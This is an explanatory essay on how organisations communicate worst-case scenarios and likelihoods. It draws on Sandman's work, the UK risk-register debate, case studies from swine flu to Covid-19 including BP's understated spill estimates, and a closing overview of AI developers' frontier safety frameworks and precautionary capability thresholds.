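Saying nothing about the worst case is harder to justify. Sandman's *Worst Case Scenarios* (2004) lists the conditions under which people don't need to know about it. There must be nothing they could usefully do to prepare, and nothing they would want to do or say if they knew. They must not already suspect the danger, or hear of it from someone else and mind that they weren't told. If the worst happens, they must agree afterwards that the organisation was right not to tell them. These conditions are almost never met in practice.

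Security is the best reason for an exception, but it usually justifies withholding details about the danger rather than its existence. The UK government does this in its 2026 guide to the register, telling readers that it has left out some highly sensitive subjects.

### Sandman on how bad and how likely

Peter Sandman is an American consultant who has advised companies and public agencies on how to talk about risk. His *Worst Case Scenarios* starts by comparing a technology that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people with one that is certain to kill ten. Both have an expected death toll of ten, but hardly anyone regards them as equal. People tend to think about either how terrible the disaster would be or how unlikely it is, and they find it difficult to keep both in mind.

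Sandman compares this to a seesaw, on which undecided people take the seat the speaker leaves empty. When chemical companies had to present their worst cases, managers who insisted that an accident was too unlikely to worry about usually heard from their neighbours how awful it would be. Other managers showed a map of the gas cloud and dwelt on how many people it could kill, until someone in the audience suggested that such an accident was very unlikely.

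The advice is therefore to give people both facts but stress the one you don't want them to dwell on. To calm an audience, a speaker should stress how bad the disaster would be, and to rouse it, how unlikely the disaster is. Sandman thinks it is even better to move gradually towards the middle, so that the audience ends up giving both facts about equal weight.

The evidence for the seesaw comes mostly from Sandman's consulting work, and a manager who faced a calm audience can't know how it would have reacted to a different speech. Sandman accepts that the method doesn't work on people who are already furious or determined not to care, and that its effects may not last. He cites a study by the National Institute for Chemical Studies that supports a slightly different claim. Plant neighbours in the study tended to become less afraid, and to think an accident less likely, when they learned what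 to do in an accident and how emergency crews would respond.

Describing mass death to make people relax also raises an ethical problem, because the manager is steering them. Sandman concedes that some will find this too manipulative, but replies that it steers people towards the two-sided truth that the worst case is both awful and unlikely. The rule of always saying both together needs no such defence.

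Sandman's warning against over-reassurance covers statements that are accurate but hard to understand. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, officials feared that a hydrogen bubble might explode and cause a meltdown. They told reporters this in such technical language that the reporters thought they were denying it. Among themselves, engineers spoke of "a humongous amount of core damage". Similarly, if a company puts the worst case in a technical appendix, few people learn of the danger, and critics who find the passage can fairly say that the company tried to hide it.

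An organisation can also over-reassure by describing a moderately bad case as the worst. Sandman's test is that an organisation should publicly discuss any scenario serious enough for its internal contingency plans, with some exceptions for security. Speakers should leave out absurd scenarios such as a Martian invasion, which would make the audience think the company is mocking it. The American chemical rules fail Sandman's test because they let companies leave deliberate attacks out of their worst case, even though fear of such attacks led Congress to restrict the reports.

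Sandman believes that people forgive a false alarm more easily than a failure to warn, just as they tolerate a smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns toast. Health agencies and campaigners may therefore describe a worst case as vividly as they like, provided they don't pretend it is likely or that they are sure of it. Simmons and Sutter's study of tornado warnings suggests that this forgiveness has limits.

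### The British dispute over candour

In 2021 a House of Lords committee called for a "presumption of publication", under which the government would release its national risk assessment unless doing so directly endangered national security. The committee also wanted a public brochure on preparedness every two years, according to Wired-Gov, a site that carries official announcements. In the foreword to the UK government's 2023 *National Risk Register*, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wrote that ministers needed to be more open than ever about the risks.

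The government now describes its approach to the register as "transparent by default", but it still aims the register at professionals, as it did in 2023. On the web page for the 2026 edition, it refers households to a website called Prepare, which mostly gives advice on what supplies to keep at home.

That advice became a national campaign, Be Ready, in October 2026. It encourages households to keep at least three days' supplies, including food, water and medicines. The National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) for 16 July, a transcript the witnesses had not had the chance to correct, describes how officials prepared the campaign. Roger Hargreaves, the civil servant in charge of emergency planning, said they had expected people to prefer hearing from somebody other than the government. People in the research said they preferred to hear from the government, so officials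 gave it a larger role. Officials also compared messages about being ready, playing one's part and lasting 72 hours. Hargreaves did not mention testing a message that included the likelihood of an emergency.

At the same hearing Angela Eagle, then security minister, said "We do not want to frighten people". She wanted to offer practical steps instead and ruled out sending a leaflet to every home, recalling that people had ridiculed an earlier one about nuclear attack. But she also wanted citizens to know what to do "and when and why", and it is hard to explain why without describing the threats. Hargreaves said that since Covid-19, official guidance had moved from very simple messages towards giving the public more information, because people had proved better at using it than officials had assumed.

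The Lords National Resilience Committee published *Are we ready? Building a culture of resilience* on 16 November. The committee welcomed Be Ready but told the government to "stop being squeamish" about threats, as London Loves Business' *Lords warn 'government appears complacent' over national security* reported. It added that the public would probably respond to honesty with trust rather than alarm. It also advised the government to take people into its confidence "as much as security will allow", as quoted in LBC's *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats such as cyberattacks*.

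Jean Coussins, who chairs the committee, defended this in an article published in Greek as *Ετοιμότητα* (Ta Nea, 2026). Coussins warned that a government that isn't straightforward risks making people cynical and driving them to unreliable sources. The article cites Sweden, which sent households a new edition of its booklet on crisis and war in 2024. In a survey, 82% of respondents welcomed the booklet and 63% planned to prepare more. This is good evidence that a frank booklet need not cause an outcry, but weaker evidence that candour builds trust, because people can welcome a booklet without trusting its author more, and many who plan to buy supplies never do.

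The committee also had evidence that the British public has little trust in official preparations. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness* (2025) covered more than 10,000 adults. CIR Magazine's *Editor's comment* reported that only 19% of them thought central government was ready for a major emergency, and 14% thought their local authority was. Most adults expected emergencies to become more common, as Coussins noted in an earlier article, but felt at best slightly prepared and informed.

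In the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) for 11 June, Sam Wise of the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi said the share of people who thought official messages reflected a genuine wish to keep them safe had fallen from about 52% to 31%. The share who thought the government was protecting itself from blame had risen from 43% to 57%.

Distrust on this scale is a reason to avoid anything that looks like concealment, but it doesn't show that candour would win people back. Many respondents to the Cabinet Office survey blamed the government's handling of the pandemic, which they saw as slow, chaotic and badly explained. Better communication would address only part of that complaint. The experiments on trust also had mixed results, so the committee was more confident about the public's reaction than the evidence allows. Its recommendation is still sound, because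 households can't judge whether three days' water is enough if they don't know what they are preparing for.

The government has replied only briefly so far. A Cabinet Office spokesperson thanked the committee and promised to review the report carefully, and the government pointed to Be Ready and a large home defence exercise it plans for 2027. In London Loves Business' *‘Britain is dangerously exposed’*, the Cabinet Office also cites more than £1 billion of investment in pandemic security. None of this addresses the charge of squeamishness. Governments normally have two months to respond formally to a Lords committee, so a fuller answer is due in January 2027.

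### "High" and "highly unlikely"

Even when a government publishes its likelihoods, the words attached to them can confuse people. The 5–25% band is "High" in the guide to the 2026 register but "highly unlikely" in Infosecurity Magazine.

The magazine's phrase comes from a different scale, a yardstick that British intelligence analysts use to turn percentages into words, according to The Record's *UK explains likelihood of catastrophic cyberattacks*, a report on the 2023 edition. The Record gives "highly unlikely" as 5–25%, but the official yardstick uses the phrase only for about 10% to 20%. The register's single band therefore spans three of the yardstick's terms, from "remote chance" at 5% through "highly unlikely" to "unlikely" at 25%.

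The two scales differ because the register ranks national emergencies against each other, whereas intelligence analysts use their yardstick for any kind of judgement, including about things that are almost certain. The labels also differ for rarer dangers: the Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), a local version of the register, labels a 1–5% chance "Medium", but an intelligence analyst would call it remote.

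The government adds to the confusion by using everyday language alongside its scale. In the guide, it calls a total failure of the electricity network "highly unlikely", though it rates this as less likely than a pandemic. Anyone who reads both the guide and the press reports could conclude that a network failure and a pandemic are equally unlikely.

People also tend to repeat labels without the numbers behind them. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article for professionals who plan for business disruptions, reports that a pandemic and a failure of the water supply have "a high likelihood of occurring". A manager who reads only that could reasonably expect both to happen, although the chance of each is at most one in four.

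A writer can avoid the problem by giving the number and the period, such as "between one chance in 20 and one chance in four over the next five years". If a label is compulsory, the writer should say what the risk is being compared with, as in "high for a national emergency, though it will probably not happen".

### The bed figures in three wordings

In the invented region that had to decide how many beds to prepare, the central estimate (the median) was 1,000, with one chance in ten of needing more than about 2,790. The health authority could announce this in several ways:

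| Announcement | What a reader is likely to believe | What the forecast implies |
|---|---|---|
| "We expect to need about 1,000 extra beds." | The number will be close to 1,000, and 2,000 would be a shock. | There is nearly a one in five chance of needing more than 2,000. |
| "We could need 2,790 extra beds." | The authority expects 2,790, or else 2,790 is the limit. | There is a nine in ten chance of needing fewer, and a 1% chance of needing more than 6,430. |
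| "Our central estimate is 1,000 extra beds, but there is a one in ten chance that we will need more than about 2,790. We are preparing for that many because a shortage would cost lives." | The authority expects about 1,000 and is preparing for more as a precaution. | This is right, though some readers may still take 2,790 for the maximum. |

All three announcements are true, but the short ones mislead because readers have to guess how far off the number could be and in which direction. The word "expect" is also ambiguous, since a statistician might take it to mean the average, which is 1,377.

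Adding "and it could be higher still" to the longest version would stop people treating 2,790 as the maximum. The authority could also mention the one-in-ten chance of needing fewer than about 360 beds, since the survey on sea-level rise found more trust among people who saw both ends of a range. It should call 2,790 "the level we are preparing for", which is accurate and harder to attack than "the worst case", because a critic with the same forecast could produce a worse case within minutes.

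The authority can't control which number an editor picks for a headline with room for only one, but it can make sure that each number makes sense when quoted alone. "A one in ten chance of needing more than 2,790 beds" makes sense on its own, unlike "up to 2,790 beds".

### Checks before publication

Whoever approves the statement should first check that the two figures come from a single analysis of the same danger over the same period, with the same allowance for measures such as vaccines. When the assumptions have to differ, as they do in the chemical plants' two cases, the statement should list the differences.

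The likelihood should be in the same sentence as the severity, because people may quote only that sentence. The likelihood also needs a time period and a clearly defined event. In the guide to the 2026 register, the government puts the pandemic's 5–25% likelihood beside the share of people who would fall ill, but gives the five-year period only on a later page.

The statement should also explain what the planning case is for. Calling it "not a prediction", as UKHSA and the Cabinet Office do, may leave a reader wondering why anyone wrote it. The bed announcement explains that the region is preparing for more beds than it expects to need because people would die if there were too few.

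People also need to know what would change the figures. Sandman suggests describing a series of warning signs in advance and telling the public when each one appears. For bird flu, the signs might be that the virus passes from birds to people, then from one person to another, and then easily between people. The health authority could announce that it will review its figures every fortnight and open more wards if admissions double. When it later raises or lowers the figures, people will be less likely to suspect that it has panicked or was hiding something.

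Finally, the statement should tell people what to do. Nancy Hey of the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, told the Lords committee that many British people don't know how to prepare for emergencies, though they don't necessarily lack the motivation. During recent floods in Spain, she said, people went down to their basements because they thought that was the official advice, when they should have done the opposite. An announcement about hospital beds could tell people where to get vaccinated and which clinics will treat minor illnesses. If there is nothing useful they can do yet, the authority should say so and give a date for the next update.

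## Five cases in which the plan and the public message came apart

The public rarely learns what an organisation's planners believed when it made an announcement. For five emergencies between 2009 and 2020, leaked papers, inquiries and a criminal case have made it possible to compare the internal figure with the public one. The figures differed in all five, but for quite different reasons.

### Swine flu, 2009

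A new H1N1 influenza virus reached Britain in late April 2009. Planners had prepared for a much more dangerous strain, with an upper planning figure of 750,000 deaths, and by July they needed figures for the new virus. On 16 July Liam Donaldson, the chief medical officer for England, told reporters that the reasonable worst case for the UK was now 65,000 deaths. About 30 people had died by then, according to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu* (2011).

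The figure of 65,000 deaths was the top of a range. In *Time for concern, not panic*, a post for the BBC, Walsh (2009) listed several possible tolls. There would be 3,100 deaths if 5% of the population fell ill and 0.1% of those people died, 19,000 if 30% fell ill and the same share of them died, and 65,000 if 30% fell ill and 0.35% of them died. Walsh stressed that none of these figures was a prediction, and admitted that journalists who are given a range tend to pick the extremes.

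The Independent's headline, *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu*, was accurate but gave only one number. Donaldson's warning that the figure was not a prediction appeared in the article.

Officials cut the worst case to 19,000 deaths in early September. By 22 October they had much better data, and the UK government's *Swine Flu Guidance for Planners* (2009) lowered the worst case to up to 1,000 further deaths. Officials now thought at most 12% of the population would fall ill by the end of the flu season, down from 30%. The known death toll on 18 March 2010 was 457, less than a hundredth of the July figure. About 320 of those deaths had occurred since the end of October, so the last worst case was about three times the actual number, which is reasonable for a worst case.

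The four UK health ministers asked Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, to review the response. In *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, Hine (2010) judged the response "highly satisfactory" overall and praised Donaldson for explaining that the figures were for planning. Even so, people got the impression that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. They often took "planning assumptions" to mean likely events. They could also see that most cases were mild, and Hine thought the contrast with the official figure could have damaged the government's credibility.

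The review also found that once modellers had data from the summer wave, they forecast the autumn wave very accurately. Officials never gave these forecasts to the public because they were still concentrating on planning assumptions. Hine recommended publishing best estimates of spread and deaths regularly, partly because a figure that comes out every week is less newsworthy. The phrase "reasonable worst case" suggests that the outcome is fairly likely, and the review asked health departments to reconsider it, but the government still uses it.

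In March 2011 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reached a similar conclusion. According to the UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011), its chair, Andrew Miller, wanted the government to explain the range and likelihood of different outcomes and make the public familiar with "most probable scenarios". The committee did not want the worst case kept secret. In a debate that September (Parallel Parliament, *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate*, 2011), Miller said that no minister could have withheld the 65,000 figure, but that focusing on the most likely scenarios might have been better communication.

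This was good advice for October 2009 but harder to follow in July. Many infected people had no symptoms, so modellers didn't know how many cases there were and couldn't work out what share were fatal. Even the 3,100 in Walsh's post was nearly seven times the final toll. A "most probable scenario" published in July might well have been several thousand deaths, which would have been too high but would have shown people that the government did not expect 65,000.

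The planning figure served its purpose. In May, officials checked whether regions could cope with several hundred thousand deaths and found gaps. By August, Hine reports, every region the government had assessed had a plan for managing its share of up to 65,000 deaths.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico, and oil began pouring from a BP well on the seabed. In its exploration plan the year before, BP had told the US government that a worst-case blowout there could release 162,000 barrels a day. After the accident, BP and the Coast Guard at first put the flow at up to 1,000 barrels a day. On 28 April the official figure rose to 5,000, where it stayed for a month.

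The 5,000 figure came from a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, traces it to an unsolicited one-page note. The scientist judged by eye how fast oil was leaving the end of the broken pipe, and left out a second leak. The scientist estimated a speed of between 7 and 30 centimetres a second and used 15 in the calculation. Using 30 would have given more than 10,000 barrels. The scientist called the result very rough and wanted to warn officials that 1,000 was far too low, but 5,000 became the new official estimate.

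BP had its own estimates, most of them much higher. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, listed them in a complaint against BP (SEC, 2012). The table gives some of them in barrels a day.

| Date of estimate | Estimate inside BP | What BP told the public soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | 64,000–146,000 | Up to 5,000 (29 April) |
| 27 April | 5,000–22,000 | Up to 5,000 (30 April) |
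| 30 April | 5,000–40,000 | Some 5,000, citing NOAA (4 May) |
| 10–11 May | 14,000–96,000 | About 5,000, perhaps "a bit above or below" (14 May) |
| 16 May | 86,600 | About 5,000, with 70,000 "highly unlikely" (22 May) |

Some of the high figures were modelled estimates of what the well could produce under certain conditions, not measurements of the leak. BP could fairly have said that it did not know the rate. But the SEC alleged that none of the 11 further pieces of evidence BP received between 30 April and 24 May supported 5,000 as a best estimate.

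On 15 May, after reading that BP stood by its estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, the engineer behind the 14,000–96,000 range e-mailed a senior executive that the well could be producing up to about 100,000. The engineer warned that BP could defend 5,000 "only based on certain assumptions". According to the SEC, the e-mail led to no discussion of whether to correct what BP had told investors. On 24 May, a tube that BP had inserted into the broken pipe collected about 6,100 barrels in a day, which was more than BP had publicly estimated was leaking, even though the tube did not catch all the oil.

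A BP executive said on 17 May that the response did not depend on the flow rate, because the company was doing everything it could. Four days later the same executive said that engineers were using the estimate of 5,000 barrels a day to design the "top kill", an attempt to force heavy mud into the well. It failed at the end of May.

Outside scientists exposed the gap. On 27 April, when the official figure was still 1,000 barrels a day, John Amos of SkyTruth, a group that studies satellite images, published an estimate of 5,000 to 20,000. On 12 May BP released 30 seconds of video of the leak. Within a day Steven Wereley, an engineer at Purdue University, had used a computer to track the billows in the plume and estimated a flow of about 72,000 barrels a day of oil and gas together, or about 36,000 barrels of oil if oil made up half the flow. BP, which was still giving out its own estimate,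 replied that nobody could estimate the flow accurately.

A government team of scientists raised the estimate in stages from 27 May. In August it concluded that the well had released between 52,700 and 62,200 barrels a day, about 4.9 million barrels in total. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* (2011) left those figures unchanged.

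In November 2012 the SEC announced that BP would pay $525 million to settle the charge that it had misled investors, then the third-largest penalty in the agency's history. Because BP settled, no court tested the allegations. But when BP pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case in January 2013, it admitted that a senior executive had obstructed a congressional inquiry, manipulated internal estimates and withheld data that contradicted the 5,000 figure, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty, Is Sentenced to Pay Record*.

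The $4 billion sentence in that case covered 14 counts, of which one was for obstruction over the false estimate and 11 were for the workers' deaths. Prosecutors also charged David Rainey, a former BP vice-president, over the estimates. In 2015 a judge dismissed the charge of obstructing Congress and a jury acquitted Rainey of making false statements, so the company's guilty plea doesn't establish that he committed a crime.

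BP had a financial reason to prefer a low number, because American law sets civil penalties for spills by the barrel. At 5,000 barrels a day for 87 days, the well would have released 435,000 barrels. In 2015 a federal judge found that 3.19 million had reached the Gulf. At the maximum rate of $4,300 a barrel, the penalty would have been about $1.9 billion for the lower figure and $13.7 billion for the higher one. BP eventually agreed to pay $5.5 billion.

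The government also withheld its own planning case. In late April or early May, NOAA asked to publish its worst-case estimates of the flow, and the White House budget office refused, according to PBS's *Government Underestimated, Underreported Oil Spill Size* (2010). The White House said it had objected to the modelling, not to publishing the estimates. Responders said the low official estimates had not weakened their operations. Staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling replied that losing the public's trust was itself harmful. People who doubt the government's figures may also doubt its assurances that beaches and seafood are safe.

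### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down over the following days. On 22 March the prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked Shunsuke Kondo, the chair of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, how much worse the accident could get.

Kondo delivered a scenario of about 15 pages on 25 March. It begins with a hydrogen explosion at reactor 1 that forces the workers to leave. Cooling then fails at the other damaged reactors and at the pool holding reactor 4's used fuel. The fuel in the pool melts and releases radioactive material into the open air. Kondo concluded that the government might have to move everyone within 170 kilometres of the plant and help people within 250 kilometres leave, an area that included Tokyo. Kan later put the population of that area at 50 million.

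On the day Kondo delivered the scenario, the government encouraged people living between 20 and 30 kilometres from the plant to leave voluntarily. It had already evacuated everyone closer. Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, presented the new advice mainly as a response to supply shortages in the area.

The 30-kilometre advice dealt with conditions at the time, while Kondo's circles showed what might follow if the workers lost control of the site. The government did not tell the public about the circles.

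Only a few senior people saw the document, which officials treated as a private paper rather than a government record. Kan began talking about the danger to Tokyo in interviews after resigning in September, and Japanese newspapers reported the contents of the scenario in December. In January 2012 Goshi Hosono, the minister who had worked with Kondo on it, explained that the government had feared causing excessive anxiety. He added that there would have been time to evacuate people even if the worst had happened.

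That second reason is a better argument for publishing the scenario than for withholding it. If residents would have had time to leave, the government could have told them so and described the events that would start an evacuation. A more serious reason for delay is that millions of people leaving Tokyo at once could have blocked the roads for those in greater danger farther north. That might justify some days of silence while officials prepared routes and transport, but it doesn't explain why they waited nine months, by which time the plant was much more stable.

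An independent commission set up by the Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation, a private think tank, reported in February 2012 that ministers had discussed the possible loss of Tokyo while playing down the risks in public. Edano told the commission he had feared a "demonic chain reaction", in which workers would abandon one nuclear plant after another. The government's own investigation committee, which did not concentrate on Kondo's scenario, criticised officials in December 2011 for delaying urgent information and giving ambiguous explanations, such as that radiation would have no "immediate" effect on health.

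The British government was more open about its worst case for the same accident. A minister confirmed to MPs that the government had used the reasonable worst-case approach, according to Parallel Parliament. Its chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, explained the results to British residents of Japan by teleconference and told those in Tokyo that even a severe release would not seriously endanger their health. But Beddington's worst case was milder than Kondo's, and it is much easier to publish a worst case that allows people to stay at home.

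### Operation Yellowhammer, 2019

Operation Yellowhammer was the British government's plan for leaving the European Union without a deal, which was due to happen on 31 October 2019 if the two sides could not agree. On 18 August the *Sunday Times* published details from a leaked summary. The flow of lorries across the Channel could fall to 40–60% of normal within a day, lorries might wait up to two and a half days to cross, and the worst disruption could last three months. The supply of some fresh foods would fall, and medicines were also at risk because most came by the same route.

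Michael Gove, the minister in charge of no-deal preparations, replied that Yellowhammer was a worst-case scenario. A government source told reporters that the document was old and described the position before Boris Johnson became prime minister on 24 July. A Cabinet Office source had told the *Sunday Times* that the document described likely outcomes, not the worst case.

On 9 September the Commons voted by 311 to 302 to make the government publish its Yellowhammer papers. Two days later ministers released a five-page summary titled "HMG Reasonable Worst Case Planning Assumptions". It was dated 2 August, nine days after Johnson took office. Rosamund Urwin, one of the journalists who had broken the story, said the leaked copy was almost identical but was titled "Base Scenario". The Scottish government said its copy had that title too.

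Critics accused ministers of changing the title to make the contents sound less likely. That is possible, but "base scenario" is ambiguous. An economist would usually mean the expected outcome, whereas an emergency planner could mean the scenario on which other plans are based. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, had reported in March that departments were planning for a reasonable worst case, so ministers did not invent that term after the leak.

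The text doesn't settle the dispute either. Most of the figures for lorries come with words such as "could", "up to" and "maximum", as one would expect in a worst case. Other lines state that something "will" happen, including the fall in fresh food and protests across the country. The text seems to mix outcomes expected after any no-deal exit with upper limits on how bad the delays might get. It gives no probabilities, so readers could not separate the two.

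It was also hard to judge how worried to be, because everything in the summary depended on Britain leaving without a deal. In June, Johnson had put the odds of that at "a million to one against". Few people believed this by August, but the government offered no better figure.

Britain left with an agreement on 31 January 2020, so the planning assumptions were never tested. No court or official inquiry has decided which title was correct. Parliament forced the government to publish the plan, but the government blacked out one paragraph, about fuel, which the *Sunday Times* had already reported.

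### Covid-19, autumn 2020

In July 2020, after the first wave of Covid-19, the British government's modelling group wrote a reasonable worst case for the winter. The group assumed that infections would rise until November and that restrictions would then stop the increase. In this scenario, 85,000 people across the UK would die of the disease between July and the following March. The government did not publish the scenario. The BBC programme *Newsnight* reported it from a leaked copy at the end of August, and the magazine *The Spectator* published more details in late October.

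By then the scenario was out of date. On 14 October the modelling group had advised that infections in England were already well above the level the scenario assumed for that point in the autumn. The modellers began work on a new worst case, and several university and public health teams produced rough scenarios to help.

Those rough scenarios reached the public first. On 31 October Johnson announced a second national lockdown for England. At the same press conference Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, showed a chart of what four teams thought might happen without new restrictions. In the highest scenario, deaths reached about 4,000 a day in December. Vallance said the scenarios were a few weeks old and spent more time on a six-week projection, but news reports concentrated on the 4,000 figure.

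Critics soon noticed that the highest scenario implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the time of the press conference, when the real figure was below 300. The team behind it had since produced lower estimates. The six-week projection also contained an error, and officials later cut its upper limit for early December from about 1,500 deaths a day to about 1,000.

On 3 November Vallance told the Commons Science and Technology Committee that the teams had produced the scenarios to help set a new reasonable worst case, and expressed regret if this had not been clear. The same committee had asked for "most probable scenarios" nine years earlier. MPs approved the lockdown on 4 November.

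The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official figures in Britain, responded on 5 November. It said the government had not consistently provided transparent, timely information about the data it used, which could confuse the public and undermine confidence in statistics. It wanted the government to publish the data and assumptions behind such figures when it first used them. The regulator did not rule on whether a lockdown was necessary. That was a separate question, because hospitals could still be in serious trouble even if the chart was badly out of date.

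In hindsight, the chart looked too high and the earlier plan too low. Deaths peaked at a little under 1,500 a day in January 2021, after a lockdown and the spread of a more contagious variant. The total from July to March was about 86,000, slightly above the "worst case" of 85,000, even by the government's narrower count, which included only deaths within 28 days of a positive test. The planners could not have known about the new variant in July.

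### How the failures differ

The table compares the main gap in each case. Some cases contain more than one.

| Case | Figure used inside | What the public heard | How the gap came to light | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu | A worst case of 65,000 deaths, and by autumn an accurate forecast | 65,000 deaths | The epidemic stayed mild, and a review followed | People took a planning case for a forecast |
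| Deepwater Horizon | Estimates of up to 146,000 barrels a day | About 5,000 barrels a day | Scientists analysed BP's video | BP gave a figure it had reason to disbelieve |
| Fukushima | Possible relocation out to 250 km | Advice for people within 30 km | Kan gave interviews and newspapers obtained the scenario | The government withheld a planning case |
| Yellowhammer | Lorry traffic down to 40–60% of normal | Little detail before August | A newspaper published a leak | The government withheld a planning case, then disputed what it was |
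| Covid-19 | A worst case of 85,000 deaths, already out of date | Up to 4,000 deaths a day | Critics compared the chart with actual deaths | People took an old scenario for a forecast |

BP's conduct was the worst of the five because its claims were about a spill already under way rather than an event that might never occur. Its own engineers had told it that 5,000 barrels a day was probably much too low. BP was also the only one of the five organisations to face legal penalties, because American law punishes companies that mislead investors or obstruct Congress, while governments seldom break any law by withholding a worst case.

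Fixing BP's statements would have taken more than better wording. Its executive repeatedly told interviewers that the figure was very uncertain, but this vague admission let the company keep repeating 5,000. An honest numerical range would have run into the tens of thousands and been much harder to reconcile with that figure. Whoever approved the filings to investors should have had to see every internal estimate and explain in writing why the public figure differed, so that the engineer's e-mail would have required an answer.

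The government could also have stopped relying on BP for information. BP was a poor source for the estimate because it would pay more for every extra barrel. The commission's staff thought that official estimates might have been more accurate if the government had used more of its own experts or released its data to outside scientists. Wereley produced a much better estimate than the official one after only a day with the video.

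During the swine flu pandemic, the government should have published the best available forecast alongside the planning case. Hine and the Commons committee both recommended this, and by October 2009 the government had a forecast good enough to use. In July it could have published the full range and said plainly that the data were too poor to show which outcome was most likely. Donaldson's careful explanations helped the journalists who attended the briefings, but they could not replace the missing forecast.

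The Covid-19 chart needed a simpler check, comparing the first weeks of each scenario with the deaths that had already occurred. This would have taken minutes and ruled out the highest line. Officials could then have corrected the six-week projection, shown it alone, and published the July worst case with an explanation of why it no longer held. Anyone comparing the July case with the October chart also needed to know that the first assumed new restrictions and the second did not.

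The Yellowhammer summary could have prevented much of the argument with one sentence at the top stating the scenario's purpose and its estimated likelihood if Britain left without a deal. It should also have listed the effects expected in any case separately from the upper limits. The summary was for officials, but a plan that circulates among several governments and dozens of departments is likely to leak, so it should be written so that a stranger can understand it.

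Fukushima is the hardest case, because publishing the scenario in the last week of March 2011 could have done real harm. Setting a fixed time limit on secrecy would have been better than deciding to say nothing. The government could have registered Kondo's paper as an official record on the day it arrived and given itself, say, two weeks to prepare transport and instructions. After that, it would have had to publish the scenario or give an independent body a written reason for the delay. People in Tokyo would still have been alarmed, but their own government would have told them about the danger and which signs meant they should leave.

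## How AI developers plan for misuse and for abilities they cannot rule out

Kondo wrote the Fukushima scenario two weeks after the accident began, but the largest AI developers try to decide in advance how they would handle a dangerous model. Each publishes the rules it intends to follow in a frontier safety framework, which covers the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them.

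AI developers create the hazard they plan for, so they can train a model more slowly, restrict who uses it or keep it off the market. A health department can't prevent a new virus from evolving. A pandemic plan therefore specifies a number of hospital beds, whereas an AI developer's framework usually requires it to treat a particular model as if it could, for example, help someone make a weapon.

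### From a feared outcome to a rule

Developers begin with a threat scenario. In one from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), people with no more than basic scientific training use AI to make a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic turns this into a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards must apply. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help such people make such a weapon. The threshold doesn't depend on how many people want to carry out an attack, because a company can test its own model but has no good way to count would-be attackers.

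Developers test the model with questions that specialists find hard. They also run trials in which some volunteers plan a task with the model's help and others have only the internet. Nobody makes a weapon in these tests, so evaluators have to judge how far success on paper would carry over to a laboratory.

A model can also improve after the tests, because the company trains it further or users find better ways to prompt it, so developers want a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set the margin at a factor of six in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. The tests had to trigger a warning while a model was still that far below the threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to show how big the margin should be. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one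 area to establish the sixfold margin.

Google DeepMind leaves a margin by setting an "alert threshold" below each of its "critical capability levels". In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed the alert threshold for help with cyber attacks without reaching the critical level, and the company sped up its work on safeguards.

The last part of the rule covers safeguards. For the weapon scenario, Anthropic uses classifiers, AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous ones. It exempts some trusted users from these checks and pays outsiders to find ways around the blocks. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who had them could run the model without any safeguards.

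OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the same approach to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, with different consequences:

| Developer | Threshold | What a model at this level could do | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability threshold | Depends on the scenario, such as significantly helping people with basic training to make a weapon | Applies its own planned safeguards, and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry |
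| OpenAI | High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | Puts safeguards in place before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Open up new routes to severe harm | Puts safeguards in place during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | Pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it had no safeguards | Draws up a response plan, which company councils review once a model passes the alert threshold |

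### "Cannot rule out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had reserved for models past the weapons threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was past the threshold, as it had done for every earlier model, but it had not concluded that the model was. In one written exercise on biological weapons, volunteers with help from Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.

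Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer to carry out tasks. The company treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

These were the first uses of precautionary classification, which means treating a model as past a threshold because testing could not rule out that it had passed it. The company acts without waiting for proof of danger. This makes sense under the cost-ratio rule if missing a dangerous ability would be far worse than guarding against one that isn't there.

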